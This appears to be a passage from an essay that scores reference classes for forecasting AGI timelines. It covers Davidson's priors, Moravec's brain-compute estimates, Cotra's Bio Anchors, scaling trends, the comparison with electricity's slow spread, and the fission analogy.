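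The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after n failures and no successes, the chance of success at the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). If each year of research counts as an attempt, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20 per cent. But the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and a 91 per cent chance in their first ten. Davidson thought this absurd for an ambitious project, so he replaced the 2 with a larger number. If the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, the chance in the next year after n failed years is 1/(300 + n).

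By the start of 2021, 65 years had failed, and the chance for the next year was 1 in 365. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 would fail is

364/365 × 365/366 × … × 379/380 = 364/380 = 0.958

The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore 4.2 per cent. Davidson based the figure of 1 in 300 on four reference classes.

| Class | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic 1 in 50 |
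| Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 |

He considered the first class the most informative. Its eleven examples took a median of 75 years, and 75 years from 1956 would be 2031. But all eleven succeeded, so the list leaves out fields that are still trying. The cautious estimate of 1 in 300 allows for this.

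Fusion belongs in the same class. If serious attempts began in 1951, 70 years had passed without success by 2021, and the chance of fusion power on a grid by 2036 is 16/385, which is also 4.2 per cent. The rule gives AI and fusion the same chance because it uses only the number of years without success, and the two fields are about the same age.

After n failed years, the rule gives even odds of success within another 299 + n years. A forecaster using it would have given the year 2255 in 1956 and 2385 in 2021. The date moved 130 years in 65, a slip rate of 2, which is the rate Peter Turchi remembered from fusion. If a forecaster were instead certain of the annual chance of success, the expected wait would never change and the slip rate would be exactly 1, as in the joke. Honest forecasters who learn each year only that the machine still doesn't exist should report later dates, so a receding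 date is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting.

Davidson's central estimate for 2036 was about 8 per cent, twice what the simple rule gives, because he also counted attempts in two other ways. In one, an attempt is a 1 per cent increase in the total work that AI researchers have ever done. AI papers had been growing by about 11 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for American research as a whole, so AI was making more attempts a year than a typical field, and this method gave 8 per cent. In the other, an attempt is a 1 per cent increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system, which gave about 15 per cent. Davidson put equal initial weight on the three methods and 10 per cent on AGI being impossible. His full range was 1 to 18 per cent.

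Unlike counting years, counting effort distinguishes AI from fusion. Congress cut American fusion funding for much of the 1980s and 1990s, so fusion researchers made fewer attempts a year than researchers in a growing field would. Fusion's chance on this measure should therefore be lower than 4 per cent.

Nobody can score the 8 per cent estimate until 2036, but some of the assumptions behind it are already out of date. In his cautious case, Davidson supposed that the most expensive training run by 2036 would cost $100 million. AI companies passed that more than a decade early. He also calculated that the central estimate should fall to 4.6 per cent if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It had not, so the method now gives a lower chance than it did in 2021, even though AI systems have become more capable since then.

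Davidson had warned that such a rule is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of his method, went further and called it "useless", because research has no clear-cut first trial. Davidson argues in defence that the results depend much more on the inputs than on the idea of separate trials. When he modelled AGI as a sequence of steps, the annual chances after about fifty years were within a factor of two of the original ones.

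His most durable result is that decades of failure don't lower the estimated annual chance of AGI by much. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, 65 years without AGI reduce it to 1 in 365. Anyone who thought in 2021 that AGI was very unlikely by 2036 must have been relying mainly on reasons other than the long wait.

### Computing power and the brain

Other forecasters expected AI to arrive once computers could match the brain's computing power. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that power from the retina, which sends the brain about a million signals about edges and movement ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each signal, so matching the retina takes 1 million × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about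 100 trillion instructions a second.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's computing speed in the 2020s. That was an excellent forecast, since by 2022 a graphics card costing about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion calculations a second. His earlier date of 2010, which critics often hold against him, was for a $10 million supercomputer with the computing power of a brain. Supercomputers had that power by 2010, but nobody knew how to turn it into intelligence.

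Others drew bolder conclusions from the same comparison. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, and Ray Kurzweil has long given 2029 for human-level AI. Neither date has passed. In 1999, Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's power was 200 times Moravec's, but if computers double in power for the same price every 18 months, that difference delays the forecast by only about twelve years.

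The argument's weak point was the link between hardware and progress. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the argument, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, one could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it was the largest computer anyone had, progress would depend on a few big machines. The second answer has held up better, since the strongest models have come from companies that could afford the largest training runs.

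Ajeya Cotra made the most careful forecast of this kind at Open Philanthropy in 2020, in a report known as "Bio Anchors". She used several biological comparisons to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person. They ranged from the computation in one person's brain from birth to adulthood to all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Davidson puts these at about 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra weighted the comparisons and estimated when companies could afford that much computation. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

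Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checks her assumptions against later data. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. She was badly wrong about algorithms. She expected researchers to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Mostly for this reason, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, when she had expected 3.6-fold. Smaller errors in the same direction, such as ignoring changes in the length of training runs, account for the rest. (Epoch AI's estimates for hardware and algorithms, given earlier, multiply to about thirteenfold.)

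If AI had to gain twelve factors of ten, roughly the distance in Cotra's model, it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth figures into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, in which the computing power needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress on harder goals. Later research found faster progress on harder goals, because researchers had already made most of the easy improvements on the old task. Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and the blogger nostalgebraist complained that she had spent it on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model too confident because it used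 single values for such rates instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

Astral Codex Ten calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late. AGI doesn't exist yet, so this judgment only compares Cotra's forecast with current forecasts, which may also be wrong. Scoring the forecast's individual claims is safer. Cotra was right that more computing power would keep making AI more capable, but wrong about how quickly effective computing power would grow. Moravec was also at least broadly right about physical tasks. He observed in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer do well on intelligence tests than to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move.

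### AI's own recent trends

A forecaster can also treat AI's recent past as the only relevant class. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that their measure of a language model's errors in predicting text fell by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. They expected this to continue, and according to Astral Codex Ten, such patterns have mostly held since, while computing power has grown enormously.

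This was the most accurate prediction about capability from any reference class, but it didn't include a date. Nobody knew in 2020 what level of error would let a model write a working program or prove a theorem. Many people now base dates on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but METR published that trend only in 2025, so it wasn't available as a forecast before 2021. Some of the credit that trend extrapolation gets for foreseeing 2026 therefore belongs to a measure that METR chose when it could already see the results.

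Fusion is a warning here, because the triple product had risen for 26 years before its trend broke in 1995.

The early scaling results also concerned text. OpenAI's researchers did not forecast when AI would speed up research, when robots would work in homes, or how much customers would pay.

### Technologies that spread slowly

Power companies began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until about 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings and train their workers before they gained much from the motors. If AI follows the same path, it will reach a similar level of use in about 2052, counting forty years from the deep learning breakthrough in 2012, or in about 2062, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

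The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor placed AI in this class in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguished the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations, each of which has its own speed limit. Their median expectation was that the transformative effects on the economy and society would take decades, but they did not give probabilities.

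A thesis about adoption can hold even if progress in the laboratory is very fast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) suggested that anyone who had moved towards their view out of disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood that view.

The 2025 essay had rejected scenarios of a sudden takeoff, but by November 2026 their emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and want early warning of AI that automates AI research. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will take years unless someone finds a faster way to test drugs.

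The economic evidence so far fits the essay's forecast of "decades". AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, but it is tiny beside the whole economy. This support is weak because the essay came out only twenty months ago, too recently to test such a forecast. Consumers took up AI products far faster than households took up electricity, partly because they already owned the computers and phones to run them on.

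The comparison with electricity is least convincing for AI research. A factory owner in 1890 had to hear about motors, buy them and rebuild the factory. An AI company can use its new model the day training ends, because it is both inventor and customer. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is what one would expect if adoption there met few obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues have contrary evidence. They had leading AI agents write research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". The two findings are compatible if AI helps most with work that is easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues do see a growing gap between such work and open-ended tasks.

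### Breakthroughs that experts dismissed

In a September 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Chemists in Berlin found the first evidence of fission in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after the speech.

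People who fear a sudden arrival of advanced AI often tell this story to argue that an expert's confident "not soon" proves little. They don't derive a date from it. The story gives no probability, but AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps puts the chance of a large jump in any decade at roughly 1 per cent.

Mathematics is the best case for the analogy. Well-informed forecasters gave low odds to AI winning Olympiad gold and to AI solving a Millennium Prize problem when both were close.

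But AI did not advance as nuclear physics did in 1938, when one discovery opened a path that most physicists had not known existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's forecast partly because he expected some new approach to make her calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten concludes that this had not happened by early 2026, and that progress had been mostly smooth and measurable. The experts who underestimated AI in mathematics did not foresee how far a known method would go.

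The story also leaves out correct dismissals. When two chemists announced in 1989 that they had achieved fusion in a jar at room temperature, most physicists soon dismissed the claim. AI Impacts points out that experts aren't poor predictors of everything, and that physicists predicted the Higgs boson before anyone detected it. A fair reference class would include every idea that experts called impossible, and nobody has compiled such a list.

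Moreover, fission has misled forecasters before, since its rapid success encouraged Homi Bhabha's forecast of fusion in 1955.

### The scorecard

The table scores each class on what its supporters said or what the class clearly implied. "None" means its supporters made no separate forecast. The test covers forecasts from before 2021, so the normal-technology row uses the older example of electricity instead of the 2025 essay.

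| Class | Number or date in advance | Capability | AI research | Physical tasks | Economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always decades away | 45 years away in 2016, and still 45 in 2023 | Too slow | Too slow | About right | Too slow for revenue |
| Ambitious research goals | 8% chance of AGI by 2036 | Open | None | None | None |
| Brain comparisons | Brain-like power in cheap machines in the 2020s; AGI in the 2050s | Hardware right, algorithms too slow | None | Right that they are hard | None |
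| AI's own trends | 11% less error per tenfold computing power | Right, but without a date | None | None | None |
| Slow spread | About 40 years to transform industry | None | Too slow so far | About right | Right so far |
| Dismissed breakthroughs | No date; nine years in the case of fission | Right about doubters, wrong about the cause | None | Wrong so far | Wrong so far |

Several of these verdicts are debatable. The "too slow" verdict for AI research depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company. Someone who believes the reviewers over METR would leave those cells undecided.

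The blanks in the table favour the classes that have them, since supporters who predicted nothing can't have been wrong. Davidson's class has no misses because it concerns a single event that could still happen at any time. Supporters of "always decades away" have more recorded errors partly because their view applies to everything. None of the six classes did well on both capability and economic effect.

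### Why some class will always fit

A reference class could do well on a scorecard like this by luck. Suppose that six classes have no predictive value, and that each has an even chance of looking right on each of four outcomes. Each class then has a 1/16 chance of getting all four right, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or 32 per cent.

There are also many more than six possible classes. Davidson's reviewers suggested ancient ambitions, such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the Moon, and the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. Computers took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and flight took more than two thousand years if one starts with the ancient Greeks. Davidson did not know what probabilities these classes would give. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi compare AI with social technologies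 such as bureaucracy in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

Even within one class, the starting date can greatly change the estimate. One could say that attempts at AGI began in 5000 BC, since people have always wanted to escape work. Davidson's rule then gives a 0.22 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, down from the original 4.2 per cent. When he gave ancient years less weight because technology advanced so slowly then, the figure rose to 3.1 per cent. The starting date therefore matters much less once the years are weighted sensibly.

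Forecasters call such exchanges "reference class tennis". One person says AI is like fusion, another replies that it is like electricity, and neither can win the argument because each comparison is true in some respect. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* objected that Davidson's rule should work equally well for mind reading and for medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had anticipated the problem. If researchers were pursuing ten transformative technologies in 2020 and he expected fewer than one to arrive every twenty years, he could not give each of them a high chance. He used this reasoning to set the limit of 1 in 100 in his second class.

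Funding can depend on which AI forecasts a funder believes. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argues that Open Philanthropy held bad AI timelines and let them control its funding.

### Choosing a class more carefully

One answer to the problem, used in Davidson's method, is to combine several classes and update their weights as evidence comes in. If someone in 1956 had given equal weight to a 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 chance of success in the first year, the next 65 years of failure would have been very surprising under the first option. By 2020, its weight would have fallen from 33 to about 7 per cent, while the weight on the 1 in 1,000 option would have risen to 56 per cent.

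The same arithmetic applies when the forecast event happens. Someone who trusted superforecasters and AI experts equally on the Olympiad question would have averaged their forecasts of 2.3 and 8.6 per cent. After the gold medals, that person should have given the experts 8.6/(2.3 + 8.6), or 79 per cent, of the weight, at least on questions about AI and mathematics. But a person still has to choose the starting weights, and Davidson said he set his by intuition.

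Supporters can also commit to predictions before they know the outcome. *AI 2027* contained enough measurable predictions for Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo to calculate how far reality lagged behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, but they gave no probabilities, so readers can't tell how much a given result should surprise them. Stating, for example, the chance that American productivity grows by less than 3 per cent a year until 2035 would fix this. Davidson proposed testing his rule on older material by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 thought would be important and checking how well the rule predicted their arrival.

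A third answer is to choose cases where progress depends on the same causes as in AI, rather than cases that just have a similar reputation. These are hard to identify. In 1955, fission seemed causally comparable to fusion because both release energy from atomic nuclei. But fusion was held back by the difficulty of confining a very hot gas, which had no counterpart in fission. The choice of cases should depend on whether the same obstacle limits both technologies.

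By that test, different outcomes call for different reference classes. AI's progress in mathematics depended on computing power and on answers that a machine could check, so AI's own trends were the natural guide. Robots have to practise in the physical world, which makes older machines more relevant. Organisations and laws are the obstacles to AI's effect on the economy, and electricity faced similar ones, so it is a relevant comparison.

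People will still disagree about what the obstacle is. For example, the AI Futures Project's forecasters and Kapoor and colleagues disagree about whether a shortage of good judgement will hold AI back in AI research once it can do the routine work, and the forecast dates depend on the answer. This disagreement might be testable, unlike one over whether AI resembles fusion. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with AI-written research papers as models improve. If expert reviewers begin to accept the papers, the case for a slow reference class will be much weaker.
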